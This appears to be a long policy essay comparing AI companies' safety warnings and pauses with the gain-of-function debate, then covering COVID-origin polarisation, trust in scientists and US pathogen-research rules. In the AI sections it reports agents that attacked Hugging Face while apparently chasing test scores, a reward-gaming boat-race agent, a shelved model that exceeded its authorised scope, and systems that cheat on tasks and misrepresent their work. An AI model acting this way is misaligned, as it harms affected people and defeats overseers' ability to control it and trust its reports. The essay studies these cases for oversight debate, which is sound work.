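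Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an acceleration, driven by AI itself, that compresses years of progress into months or less. If AI systems could do all the research, every improvement would add to the supply of researchers, and those researchers would produce the next improvement. But ideas get harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. Chan and colleagues express the balance between these two effects as *r*, the return to extra research labour (λ) divided by the rate at which new ideas get harder to find (β). Progress keeps accelerating if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

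Estimates from past progress in three areas of AI put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. The average values are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling in the quality of AI software would then take (1/2)^(1.40 − 1.01), or about 76 percent, of the time the previous doubling took. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) = about 17 months.

By then progress would be more than ten times as fast as it is now, and a year's worth would take about five weeks.

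The paper acknowledges how uncertain this is. The calculation assumes that AI does all the research and that neither computing power nor data runs short. The 90 percent ranges for *r* are roughly 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so two of the three include values at which no explosion would happen. The estimates also come from years in which companies were rapidly adding computing power, which may have caused some of the progress attributed to better software. A plausible change to one unmeasured number reverses the conclusion. A better estimate would require knowing how companies divide their research spending between people and computing, which mostly only the companies know.

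### Why the warnings don't remove the conflict of interest

Many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic are about to become very rich. Guggenheim (2026), in *AI's Economic Reckoning*, writes of soon-to-be billionaires among them who are looking for charities to support. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company is winning the race that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to slow. A company in the lead has less to fear from a slowdown than one trying to catch up. Amodei writes that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

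Fouchier described the same virus as highly contagious to one audience and much less so to another, and the two descriptions could not both be right. AI companies also address different audiences. According to Karpf, Anthropic is telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion, while Amodei tells the public about botnets. These claims don't contradict each other, because a technology that could do a large share of the world's work could also do a great deal of damage. A company would contradict itself if it predicted rapid progress to investors and slow progress to regulators, or if it told customers that a model was controllable and Congress that it was not. Nothing in the letter or the essay is a contradiction of this kind.

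Sincerity doesn't settle the matter either. Reed Albergotti, a journalist with long experience of corporate spin, judges in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025) that Amodei and Clark "aren't faking it". He is probably right, but people who sincerely fear their own product can still be mistaken, just as virologists could be mistaken in trusting their own precautions.

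### Are they exaggerating?

In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a speech published in October 2025, Clark (2025) described a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, he said, we turn on the light and find real creatures. He said he was "deeply afraid" and urged the public to force companies like his to publish data on jobs, child safety and systems that don't do what their makers intend.

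David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House adviser on AI, replied on October 14 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). In regulatory capture, a company gets the rules written to suit itself. Sacks said Anthropic was mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was hurting startups.

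Clark called the attack perplexing. His company had supported SB 53, a California law that requires AI developers to be more open and protects whistleblowers, but he said it did so only because Congress had not acted. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that he preferred one national standard, with thresholds to protect startups. The investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys", and Fortune (2025) noted that his firm had invested in the company.

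SB 53 is a poor example of regulatory capture. Anthropic, the only major AI company to support the law publicly, must also comply with it. The law exempts small companies, so it is poorly suited to hurting startups. Chan and colleagues likewise want the strictest reporting and audits for frontier companies, including the employers of several coauthors.

Critics have a better case against some of the later proposals. Amodei wants the government to help companies coordinate in ways that antitrust law may forbid. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, called this "a cartel by any other name". Even if the danger is real, an agreement among the leading companies about how fast to go would also protect their lead. Anthropic also wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on the output of a better one. This might keep dangerous abilities from spreading,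 but it would also stop competitors from copying Anthropic's products cheaply. Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on models that anyone can download (Willison, 2026), but it did not sign an industry letter supporting them.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, says the companies emphasise security because they plan to sell cybersecurity products. "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked at a conference in September. That could explain some of the publicity about hacking, but not the break-in at Hugging Face, a different company, or the actions that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded in its own tests. Huang has an interest too, since a slower race would probably mean fewer orders for his chips.

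The charge of exaggeration is hardest to dismiss when a warning is about the future. Outsiders can confirm that agents attacked Hugging Face, but the figure of 6 to 12 months in Amodei's botnet scenario is his own judgement. He may know things that justify it, but readers can't tell whether he does.

### Are they playing the danger down?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligent AI, thinks the July letter was too mild. The letter begins by saying that AI could create a much better future but that this "outcome is not guaranteed". Soares wrote that experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 percent or above 90 percent, and that officials would immediately close a bridge if experts disagreed like this about its safety. He also objected to the phrase "emerging risks", which could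 mean hacking to one reader and the end of humanity to another. Thezvi, who supports the letter, agrees that the wording is as ambiguous as possible and thinks the ambiguity was deliberate, because it let people sign without agreeing on how bad the danger is. The virologists' 2014 petition had similarly broad wording.

Another version of the charge concerns what the companies do. The commentator Liron Shapira said in a debate that Anthropic's employees are genuinely worried, but that by building AI anyway they make it seem acceptable for anybody to build it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought AI companies were putting competition before safety, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development*. The sponsors of three state laws on AI safety made much the same complaint in a letter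 published by the New York State Assembly (2026), blaming the companies' "rush to build".

Amodei argues that if careful companies don't build AI, the world will lose its benefits or authoritarian governments will build it instead. Defenders of the ferret experiments similarly argued that nature might produce the same virus anyway. Such arguments can be correct, but people can also use them to excuse almost anything, because someone else might always do the dangerous thing first. In Amodei's favour, he is asking for limits that would apply to his own company.

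### What caution has cost them

Companies' sacrifices are better evidence of their beliefs than their writing is. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. After the change, it would not pause without a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Seven months later Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down.

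OpenAI gave up more, though mostly after something had gone wrong. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the Hugging Face break-in was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it forced the company to pause training. The pause lasted a little more than two weeks, after which OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited group of users. In September it again paused training of its most capable models, this time until it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026). It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

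Neither charge explains everything, since a company that talked about danger only for publicity would have little reason to hold back a finished product, and one determined to hide the danger would be unlikely to have said why it was pausing. The companies' behavior still reflects poorly on them, because they accept limited sacrifices after an incident but want any larger sacrifice to apply to everyone at once.

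Axios calls their situation a prisoner's dilemma. Each company might prefer that all of them slow down rather than race, but each gains by carrying on, whatever the others do. On this view, Anthropic would have lost customers and researchers by keeping its old pledge without making the world much safer, because a less careful rival would have taken its place. Sacks, unconvinced, says the easiest way not to build superintelligence is for the companies to agree not to build it, and that demanding their preferred regulations first will look like blackmail. He has a point that the companies are free to do more, although antitrust law may prohibit competitors from agreeing to hold back a product.

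It was easier for flu researchers to agree to stop the disputed experiments in 2012 than it would be for AI researchers to agree to a similar pause. Very few laboratories were involved, and the flu researchers didn't have investors who would lose billions if a rival kept going.

Employees who leave an AI company can show more clearly what they believe. Coxon gave up unvested shares, according to a September 2026 NDTV report. His warning is therefore hard to call marketing, though it could still be wrong.

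### Scientists who doubt the catastrophe

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, disagrees with both about the danger. *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Zador and LeCun, 2019) argues that people confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate, and that this urge evolved in social animals and won't appear in a machine unless somebody builds it in. LeCun also thinks that large language models don't understand the physical world and can't plan well, and Alliancy reported in September 2026 that he still doesn't consider them a viable path to human-level intelligence. If he is right, warnings about today's systems concern the wrong technology.

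LeCun also has a financial interest in this debate. He was chief AI scientist at Meta for years, and he left to start a company that works on the alternative to language models he recommends. His company would be harder to fund if investors came to believe that language models would soon do everything. Neither this nor Anthropic's share sale is a good reason to ignore LeCun's or Amodei's arguments.

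Albergotti wrote in October 2025 that because AI makes basic mistakes, it would need human supervision for most tasks for the foreseeable future. Results from 2026 count against part of this. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems can now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days, whereas in 2023 they could manage only tasks that take a few seconds. Anthropic says that the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August, though its own models made the ratings. Albergotti's claim still held for most tasks in August.

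The argument about dominance has held up better as a description of machines than as a reason not to worry about them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were apparently trying to score higher on a test, and nobody has shown that they were seeking power. Clark describes an earlier case, from 2016, in which an AI agent at OpenAI learned to play a boat-racing game. The agent earned more points by driving in circles through the same target, crashing and catching fire each time, than it could by finishing the race. A system with such a simple aim can still do harm if it is capable enough and its makers have specified the aim badly.

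Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, is hard to group with LeCun. He has argued for years that these systems are unreliable on problems unlike those in their training data, and in September 2026 he disputed that GPT-6 Astra is human-level general intelligence, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026). But he signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. His reputation rests partly on the failure of the current approach, so rapid progress is awkward for him. Chan and colleagues concede some of his points. Systems still disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, and GPT-6 fails at some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve. Unreliability makes an intelligence explosion less likely, because people have to keep correcting the systems, but it makes accidents more likely if companies give them important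 work anyway.

### Who does the checking

The virologists' critics could dispute Fouchier's estimate because the government collected accident reports from all the relevant laboratories. Public funding did not make this reporting system independent, but the critics could redo Fouchier's calculations without his permission.

AI developers pay for much of the research on the safety of their own systems, run many of the tests and decide what to publish. Company researchers can work on models that academics can't see, and their findings have often been unfavourable to their employers. But a safety researcher at such a company has an interest in concluding both that the danger is serious enough to need more safety research and that it is manageable enough for the company to keep building. Chan and colleagues say that existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies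 or don't specify which figures a company must report. Companies use their newest systems internally before anyone else does, so outsiders could miss the start of an acceleration.

Embedded evaluators would help with some of this. They could check whether a company ran the tests it promised, whether a pause stopped the training it was supposed to stop, and whether the company reported its incidents. They could observe a model's training as well as test the finished model. They could also count how often agents exceed their instructions in ordinary work, which would be much closer to an accident rate than anything available now.

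Evaluators working inside a company could not check whether a model that behaves well in tests will keep behaving well when it matters. A Google DeepMind employee who signed the letter gave this as his reason for wanting the option of a slowdown, and the evaluators would have no better test than he does. They also could not measure what *r* will be after full automation until full automation happens. They might narrow the range by examining a company's spending and experiments, but two evaluators with the same data could still disagree about a system that nobody has built.

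Evaluators with access may also be unable to publish all their evidence. Anthropic may have had a good reason to cut evidence from METR's report, but the public then had to trust the evaluators' summary.

Amodei compares his evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Bank supervisors answer to the state, and a bank can't send them away for writing something unwelcome. An evaluator admitted under a voluntary commitment has no such protection. Evaluators might worry about offending a company that can withdraw their access, much as Imperiale had thought about the NIH when he voted on the ferret papers. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require companies to admit accredited auditors or official evaluators.

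## How did the origin of COVID-19 become a party question, and what happened to trust in scientists?

Few people outside biology followed the ferret experiments or the petitions of 2014. Most Americans first heard of gain-of-function research during the pandemic, in an argument over who was to blame for COVID-19. That argument continued after the emergency ended. In August 2026 a Senate committee voted along party lines to hold Anthony Fauci in contempt of Congress, although scientists still didn't know for certain where the virus had come from.

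### Two coincidences

Each hypothesis has a coincidence in its favour that the other has to explain.

The case for the natural-spillover hypothesis centers on the Huanan market in Wuhan, where traders sold live wild animals. The virologist Robert Garry, who co-wrote "Proximal Origin", told a Senate committee that 27 of 41 early hospital patients had direct exposure to the market (Garry, 2024). Even the patients from December 2019 with no known link to the market lived close to it, and no early cases clustered around the Wuhan Institute of Virology across the river. If the virus escaped from a laboratory, it would be odd for the first visible outbreak to occur at one of the few places in the city that sold such animals. Supporters of the lab-leak hypothesis answer that doctors found cases near the market because they were looking there. Garry calls this misleading, because several hospitals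 had independently diagnosed cases before anyone knew that a new disease was spreading.

The coincidence that favors the lab-leak hypothesis is that the outbreak began in Wuhan. Richard Ebright, a Rutgers biologist, told the same committee that the city's laboratories held the world's largest collection of bat coronaviruses related to SARS, as well as the full genome of the closest relative of the COVID-19 virus identified before the outbreak (Ebright, 2024). The bats that carry such viruses live far from the city. In *Richard Ebright's Testimony on the Origins of COVID-19*, he adds that Wuhan laboratories proposed research in 2018 to obtain viruses with features that match the pandemic virus in detail.

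One such feature is the furin cleavage site, a short section of the virus's spike protein that helps it enter human cells. Some other coronaviruses have one, but when Undark examined the dispute in 2021, scientists had not found one in this virus's closest known relatives. Defenders of a natural origin reply that the first SARS virus also appeared far from the bats that carry its relatives. The American agency that received the 2018 proposal rejected it, and nobody has shown that anyone did the work anyway.

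David Relman, the Stanford microbiologist, told Undark that proving a natural origin would require finding an infected animal and showing that a person caught the virus from it before any other known case. Proving a leak would require showing that a laboratory had the virus before the first cases, and how it probably got out. Nobody has done either. The bat virus that Ebright mentions is 96 percent similar to the pandemic virus, which leaves about 1,200 differences in a genome of 30,000 letters, far too many for it to be the direct parent.

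An advisory group to the World Health Organization (WHO) reported in June 2025 that the weight of the available evidence suggested a spillover from animals. The group could neither investigate nor exclude a laboratory accident, because China had not provided the records the group requested. One member resigned shortly before publication, and three others had their names removed from the report.

### What the intelligence agencies and the experts think

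American intelligence agencies disagree about the origin of COVID-19. In January 2025 the CIA joined the FBI and the Department of Energy in judging a research-related incident more likely, while four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council still favoured natural contact with an animal. These judgements appear in a council memo that the campaign group US Right to Know obtained through a lawsuit. *The Lab-Leak Memos*, a newsletter post by Hart that favours the lab-leak hypothesis, quotes the confidence levels as moderate for the FBI and low for the CIA and the Department of Energy.

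In intelligence reports, low confidence means the information is scant, fragmentary or of doubtful quality, so the CIA's change was small. Klepper (2025), in *The CIA believes COVID most likely originated from a lab*, reported that the change did not result from new intelligence. The Biden administration had ordered the review, and President Trump's new CIA director released it. According to U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*, the agencies were still planning a panel of outside experts that month.

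None of this doubt appears in *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, a release from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) under Tulsi Gabbard. The same office handed over the divided memo in June 2026. The dispute over withheld records continued in November, when *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* (Kamb, 2026) reported that a retired officer was contesting the office's claim that it could release no more.

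Scientists lean towards a natural origin, but many are unsure. *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other specialists in 47 countries. On average, they put the chance of a natural origin at 77 percent and of a research-related accident at 21 percent. One in five put the chance of a non-natural origin at 50 percent or more, and 51 percent said major gaps in knowledge remained.

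Only 15 percent of the invited experts completed the survey, which excluded China and other countries that Freedom House rates as not free. Medical Brief reports that some people on social media called it an important global survey and others called it a fake study. The 74 virologists and 78 epidemiologists gave similar answers, with no statistically significant difference. That counts a little against the suspicion that virologists favour a natural origin only to protect their field, though with groups this small the survey could have missed a moderate difference.

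Professional superforecasters gave almost the same answer. Their combined estimate put the probability of a natural origin at about 75 percent, according to *Superforecasting the origins of the Covid-19 pandemic*. Good Judgment's *Superforecasting Covid Origins* (2024) reports that they exchanged more than 750 comments between December 2023 and February 2024. John Halstead, a philosopher making a documentary on the subject, was behind both exercises, but the participants were different.

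A well-informed person could therefore think a natural origin is about three times as likely as a lab leak and still want an investigation. American politicians have rarely taken that position in public.

### How the question acquired a party

Few people can evaluate this evidence themselves. The political scientist John Zaller argued in 1992 that people form most of their opinions on subjects far from their own experience from politicians and commentators, and accept more from those on their own side. Signals from a party's leaders or media about what people like their supporters believe are called elite cues. Supporters' opinions tend to move together when leaders of both parties agree, but when the leaders disagree, the opinions of supporters who follow politics most closely move furthest apart. Cues can also lead people to reject a claim because an opponent made it. Following cues can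 be reasonable, since people who can't check a claim have to rely on someone.

In an experiment published in 2022, Flores and colleagues asked people in seven countries, including the United States, about plans for managing COVID-19. People liked a plan better when their own party's leaders proposed it than when the other party's leaders did. Plans from experts, or from both parties together, divided people less.

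Cues about the origin began in February 2020, when Tom Cotton, a Republican senator, asked on television whether the virus had come from a laboratory in Wuhan. He said he had no evidence that it had. A *Washington Post* headline called this a conspiracy theory that had already been debunked. Nobody had debunked it, and the newspaper corrected the story 15 months later. (Cotton still tells the story as one of vindication: Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Chairman Cotton Statement on CIA Findings on Covid Origins* (2025) accuses the "liberal media" of covering for China.)

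On April 30 Trump said he had seen evidence that gave him a high degree of confidence that the virus came from a laboratory, but he would not say what it was. Nikolai Petrovsky, an Australian immunologist, was then trying to publish computer models suggesting that the virus was unusually well adapted to human cells. He told Undark that after Trump spoke, much of the left-wing media decided to portray the whole idea as a conspiracy theory. A biology preprint server rejected his paper. Most of the reporters who called him worked for right-wing outlets, and he had to stop some of them from reporting that the virus was definitely man-made.

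The server's operators were cautious because in January they had posted a paper claiming an "uncanny similarity" between the new virus and HIV. Its authors withdrew it within days, but conspiracy websites had already spread it. The operators then turned away every paper that claimed a human-made origin until a journal had reviewed it. Jamie Metzl of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told Undark that many scientists and reporters were also afraid of lending support to Trump's rhetoric when he was talking about a "Chinese virus" and attacks on Asian Americans were rising. Both concerns were reasonable, but because of them a scientific question got less of a hearing when Trump raised it.

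On February 8, 2021, Facebook began removing posts claiming that COVID-19 was man-made. The rule didn't strictly cover the claim that a natural virus had escaped from a laboratory, but few users would have noticed the distinction, which the *Lancet* letter had also ignored. On May 17, the fact-checking site PolitiFact withdrew its "Pants on Fire" verdict on the claim that the virus was man-made, and Facebook dropped its rule on May 26.

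No new evidence that anyone had manufactured the virus had appeared in those months, but different people were now asking about its origin. In a letter to *Science* in May, 18 scientists, Relman among them, called both hypotheses viable. On the day Facebook changed its rule, Biden ordered the intelligence agencies to report on the origin within 90 days. Trump was out of office, so Democrats could take the question seriously without seeming to help him. Facebook had mistakenly treated a claim that lacked good evidence as if it had been disproved. When it reversed itself, people who had suspected a leak could reasonably feel that the company had silenced them for no good reason.

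### Fauci before the Senate

The parties could still cooperate in 2023, when the House voted 419 to 0 to declassify intelligence about the Wuhan laboratory. In June 2024, Garry and Ebright testified at a Senate hearing chaired by a Democrat, Gary Peters, with Rand Paul as the senior Republican. *Origins of COVID-19*, the statement of another witness, Koblentz (2024), gives the hearing's subtitle as "An Examination of the Available Evidence". The committee heard the cases for both a natural and a laboratory origin.

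By 2026 Paul was chairman, and he subpoenaed Fauci. Days before the hearing on July 29, he released more than 1,000 pages of what he said was Fauci's diary. Paul wrote that what Fauci "wrote privately and what he told the country are two different stories", according to KIOS's *Anthony Fauci invokes Fifth Amendment in Rand Paul Senate hearing* (2026). CityNews' *Anthony Fauci again faces questions from Senate Republicans about pandemic origins* (2026) notes that Fauci had already described some of the uncertainty in the diary in his 2024 memoir and in interviews. More than 150 scientists signed a letter calling the accusations against him absurd. In 2024, a Republican-led House subcommittee had found no evidence of wrongdoing by Fauci, although it concluded that the pandemic likely began with a laboratory accident.

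At a 2026 Senate hearing on COVID, Fauci refused to answer more than 100 questions, invoking his constitutional right against self-incrimination. Senator Rand Paul, who led the hearing, argued that Fauci had nothing to fear because Biden had pardoned him in January 2025. But the pardon did not cover anything he might say in 2026, so prosecutors could still charge him with lying at the hearing. Reuters' *Fauci invokes Fifth Amendment at Rand Paul-led US Senate COVID hearing* (2026) reports that he declined to tell Senator Josh Hawley what day it was. *Anthony Fauci repeatedly invokes Fifth Amendment at contentious COVID-19 US Senate hearing* (Gungor, 2026) reports Hawley's claim that Fauci was silent because he had done "all kinds of terrible things". But Fauci was following his lawyers' advice and would not answer even a question about the date, so his refusal to answer any particular question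 gives no clue about the answer. The hearing added nothing to what was known about the virus.

The committee voted to hold Fauci in contempt a week later. Before the vote, Paul said it concerned only the refusal to testify, while Peters warned it would weaken the committee by giving future witnesses a reason to resist, according to WUSF's *Senate Homeland Security committee votes to hold Fauci in contempt of Congress* (2026). Raw Story's *Trump officials secretly stall Fauci prosecution over fatal flaw* (2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that the case had stalled by the end of August because officials in Trump's administration were skeptical of it.

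In November Jay Bhattacharya, now director of the NIH, asked *Nature* to investigate whether Fauci and others had secretly helped write "Proximal Origin". Kristian Andersen, the paper's lead author, denied that they had. The *Los Angeles Times* commentary *Trump administration renews its attack on Anthony Fauci with a discredited claim* (2026), which favours a natural origin, describes Bhattacharya as holding a grudge because Fauci disparaged his views on pandemic policy.

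### Majorities in both parties

In polls, opinion on a laboratory origin divides less neatly into Republican belief and Democratic disbelief than these hearings might suggest. In March 2020, six weeks before Trump's claim, Pew Research Center asked whether the virus had come about naturally or somebody had made it in a laboratory. Politico and Harvard asked in June 2021 whether it had leaked from a laboratory, and the *Economist* and YouGov asked in early 2023 whether it was true that the virus originated in a laboratory in China.

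| Poll | Answer counted | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, March 2020 | Made in a laboratory, on purpose or by accident | 37% | 21% |
| Politico–Harvard, June 2021 | Leaked from a laboratory | 59% | 52% |
| *Economist*/YouGov, early 2023 | "Definitely" or "probably" true | 85% | 53% |

The three polls asked different questions, so their results aren't directly comparable. Someone who thought a natural virus had escaped had no obvious answer to choose in the first poll, and the last poll offered a single statement to accept or reject, which tends to raise agreement. Even so, the 16-point gap in the first poll shows that Trump's remarks in April can't have started the division, although Cotton and conservative broadcasters had already been raising the subject for weeks. The gap was only 7 points in June 2021, shortly after Biden ordered his review, which is consistent with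 Democrats taking their cue from him.

The New Atlantis observes that opinion on the origin is a sign of party identity, which would make it a belief that people hold or voice partly to show which party they belong to. That description needs some qualification if half of Democrats agree with most Republicans. The parties may differ more in how certain they are than in which origin they favor. A Democrat who says "probably" and a Republican who says "definitely" count the same in the table, but the Republican will find it much easier to support prosecuting Fauci. Republican leaders also make claims about a cover-up and Fauci's guilt, but a person can suspect a leak without accepting either.

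### Trust in scientists

For years, Pew has also asked people how much confidence they have in scientists to act in the public's best interests. The table shows the share who answered "a great deal" or "a fair amount".

| Date | Republicans | Democrats | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | 85% | 91% | 87% |
| October 2023 | 61% | 86% | 73% |
| October 2024 | 66% | 88% | 76% |
| October 2025 | 65% | 90% | 77% |

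In January 2019, before the pandemic, 86 percent of all adults had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists. Nearly all of the later decline was among Republicans, whose confidence has recovered only slightly. But about two-thirds of Republicans still express at least a fair amount of confidence, so the claim that the pandemic destroyed trust in science is an exaggeration.

The parties had also begun to diverge before the pandemic. In 2019, 43 percent of Democrats and 27 percent of Republicans had "a great deal" of confidence in scientists. The sociologist Gordon Gauchat found that conservatives trusted science more than liberals or moderates did when his survey data began in the 1970s, but trusted it the least by 2010. This decline began decades before the lab-leak dispute, so the dispute can't explain it.

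### Did the origin dispute cause the loss?

Alwine and colleagues did not test their claim that the lab-leak hypothesis was feeding an anti-science movement. Critics of the virologists blame the early dismissals instead, and say people stopped trusting scientists who had claimed to know more than they did. Both sides assume that the origin dispute caused much of the loss of trust in scientists.

Pew's figure for trust in scientists among all adults fell from 84 percent in November 2020 to 77 percent in December 2021. The lab-leak hypothesis became respectable in 2021, but there were also vaccine mandates and bitter arguments over masks and closed schools that year, so the timing can't settle whether the lab-leak dispute caused the decline.

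Trust in Fauci himself is more informative. The health-research organisation KFF found that the share of Republicans who trusted him for reliable information on the virus fell from 77 percent in April 2020 to 48 percent in September. Paul did not begin questioning him about money for Wuhan until spring 2021. Republican trust in him fell while he and Trump were disagreeing publicly about masks, reopening and treatments. In its report on the 2026 hearing, Reuters also traces conservative anger at Fauci to lockdowns, masks and vaccines.

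The two tables allow a rougher test of whether belief in a laboratory origin itself reduced trust in scientists. Between 2020 and 2023, that belief rose by 48 points among Republicans and 32 points among Democrats. If it were responsible for the loss of trust, trust should have fallen about two-thirds as much among Democrats as among Republicans. Instead, it fell 5 points among Democrats and 24 among Republicans. The changes in wording make the figures for belief unreliable, and a Democrat who suspects an honest accident may think no worse of scientists for it. Still, the difference is too large for suspicion of a leak alone to explain.

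Americans also lost trust in doctors and hospitals, which had nothing to do with Wuhan. Perlis and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 440,000 American adults and found that the share with a lot of trust in doctors and hospitals fell from 71.5 percent in April 2020 to 40.1 percent in January 2024. Epidemics may reduce trust even when no one suspects an accident. The economists Eichengreen, Aksoy and Saka studied earlier outbreaks around the world and found that people who lived through one between the ages of 18 and 25 trusted scientists less for years afterwards, although they thought no worse of science itself.

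Distrust of scientists may also make it easier to believe that they started a pandemic and hid it. Agley and Xiao (2021) found that Americans with little trust in science were more likely to believe several unsupported stories about the virus. Surveys taken at a single point in time can't show whether distrust caused such beliefs or resulted from them.

Floyd Zhang (2023) tested experimentally how open partisanship affects trust in scientists. *Nature* had endorsed Biden for president in 2020, and Zhang showed the endorsement to a random half of about 4,000 Americans. Trump supporters who saw it trusted the journal much less and scientists in general slightly less, while Biden supporters' views hardly changed. A scientific institution can lose the trust of one party just by appearing to side with the other, even if all its science is right. The early dismissals of the lab-leak hypothesis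 may have had a similar effect on Republicans, who saw experts and journalists reject a claim that Trump had made.

In a comparable test for the origin, researchers would tell one group of people that a laboratory accident had probably caused the pandemic, tell a second group that scientists had also hidden their doubts about it, and tell a third group neither. If trust fell mainly in the second group, the damage would come from the concealment, which scientists can avoid even when they can't prevent an accident. The researchers would also need to ask about virologists separately, because Pew's question covers all scientists, and a Republican who no longer believes virologists about laboratory safety might still have a fair amount of confidence in scientists as a whole.

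## What did the political fight do to the rules on pathogen research?

While senators argued about Fauci's diary, officials were rewriting the rules for pathogen experiments. The Biden policy of May 2024 came out of long talks with scientists. By the time President Trump's replacement policy appeared in July 2026, most Republican voters thought the virus had come from a laboratory, and it was hard to separate the rules from the argument over blame.

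### From review to prohibition

The United States Government (2024) published the Biden policy on May 6, 2024, to take effect on May 6, 2025. It divided risky research into two categories. Category 1 covered studies that used a listed agent or toxin and from which scientists could reasonably anticipate one of several harmful outcomes (Virginia Tech, *Research Categories applicable to the U.S. Government Policy for Oversight*). Category 2 covered research involving pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential and required special government oversight (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025). Officials also described kinds of study that would normally stay out of Category 2, including much of the work on antiviral drugs (guidance reproduced by Texas Tech University).

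The policy covered more experiments than the previous rules, but fewer than an earlier proposal that many scientists had feared, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Marc Lipsitch, who had wanted tighter rules since before his 2014 accident estimate, gave it an A minus. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) of the *New York Times* that the policy was much clearer and more specific than the old guidance, but that he was disappointed the public would not get detailed information about the riskiest projects.

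Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, on May 5, 2025, one day before the Biden administration's 2024 policy was due to take effect. Universities had already prepared for that policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. In the order, Trump accused the Biden administration of allowing dangerous research "with insufficient levels of oversight" and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The new policy was due in early September 2025 and came out almost eleven months late.

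| | May 2024 policy | May 2025 order | July 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Covers** | Listed agents with harmful outcomes in prospect, and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential | Any infectious agent or toxin, if the research seeks or achieves one of seven outcomes | Any biological agent, with the same seven outcomes |
| **Who reviews** | Scientist and institution flag a study, and the funding agency decides | Agencies choose what to suspend and report exceptions to the White House | Scientist and institution, then one independent body that advises the funding agency |
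| **Forbids** | Nothing outright | Funding in countries of concern or with poor oversight; suspends it elsewhere | All federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research, and of life-science research involving countries or entities of concern |

Federal agencies can suspend or end a grant if the recipient breaks its conditions. Trump's order required them to write specific consequences into every life-science grant, and the 2026 policy keeps most of those consequences. A violator may lose current funding immediately and be ineligible for new federal life-science money for up to five years, and a university may be held responsible for a violation by one of its scientists. Recipients must also agree that following the rules is material to the government's decision to pay them. A false certification could therefore lead to a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding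 the government, according to a legal analysis in Mondaq (2026).

The health department, HHS, says the new policy is based on the consequences of research "rather than a limited list of pathogens". That describes the change in Category 1 fairly well, but Category 2, which contained the experiments people had argued about since 2011, already depended on what a pathogen could do.

### Seven outcomes, two categories

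The seven outcomes in the 2026 policy are:

- making a biological agent more harmful;
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it;
- making it resist treatment or escape detection;
- making it more stable or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated.

A footnote adds mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life.

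The United States Government (2026) prohibits funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of these outcomes and that could have significant negative consequences for society. Research that "could potentially result in" one of these outcomes, with the same possible consequences, belongs to a separate category called potential dangerous gain-of-function research. It may receive funding after the independent body has checked that it isn't the prohibited kind.

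The prohibition is reasonably clear for a team that sets out to produce one of the outcomes. Fouchier and Kawaoka tried to make bird flu spread between mammals, and a similar proposal would now get no federal money. The rule is less clear for researchers with other aims, because the category then depends on how likely the outcome is, and the policy describes likelihood only in words. An outcome that experts consider "technically possible, but highly unlikely" doesn't count. One they would expect "with a non-trivial likelihood" puts the study in the potential category, and a "substantial risk" puts it in the prohibited one.

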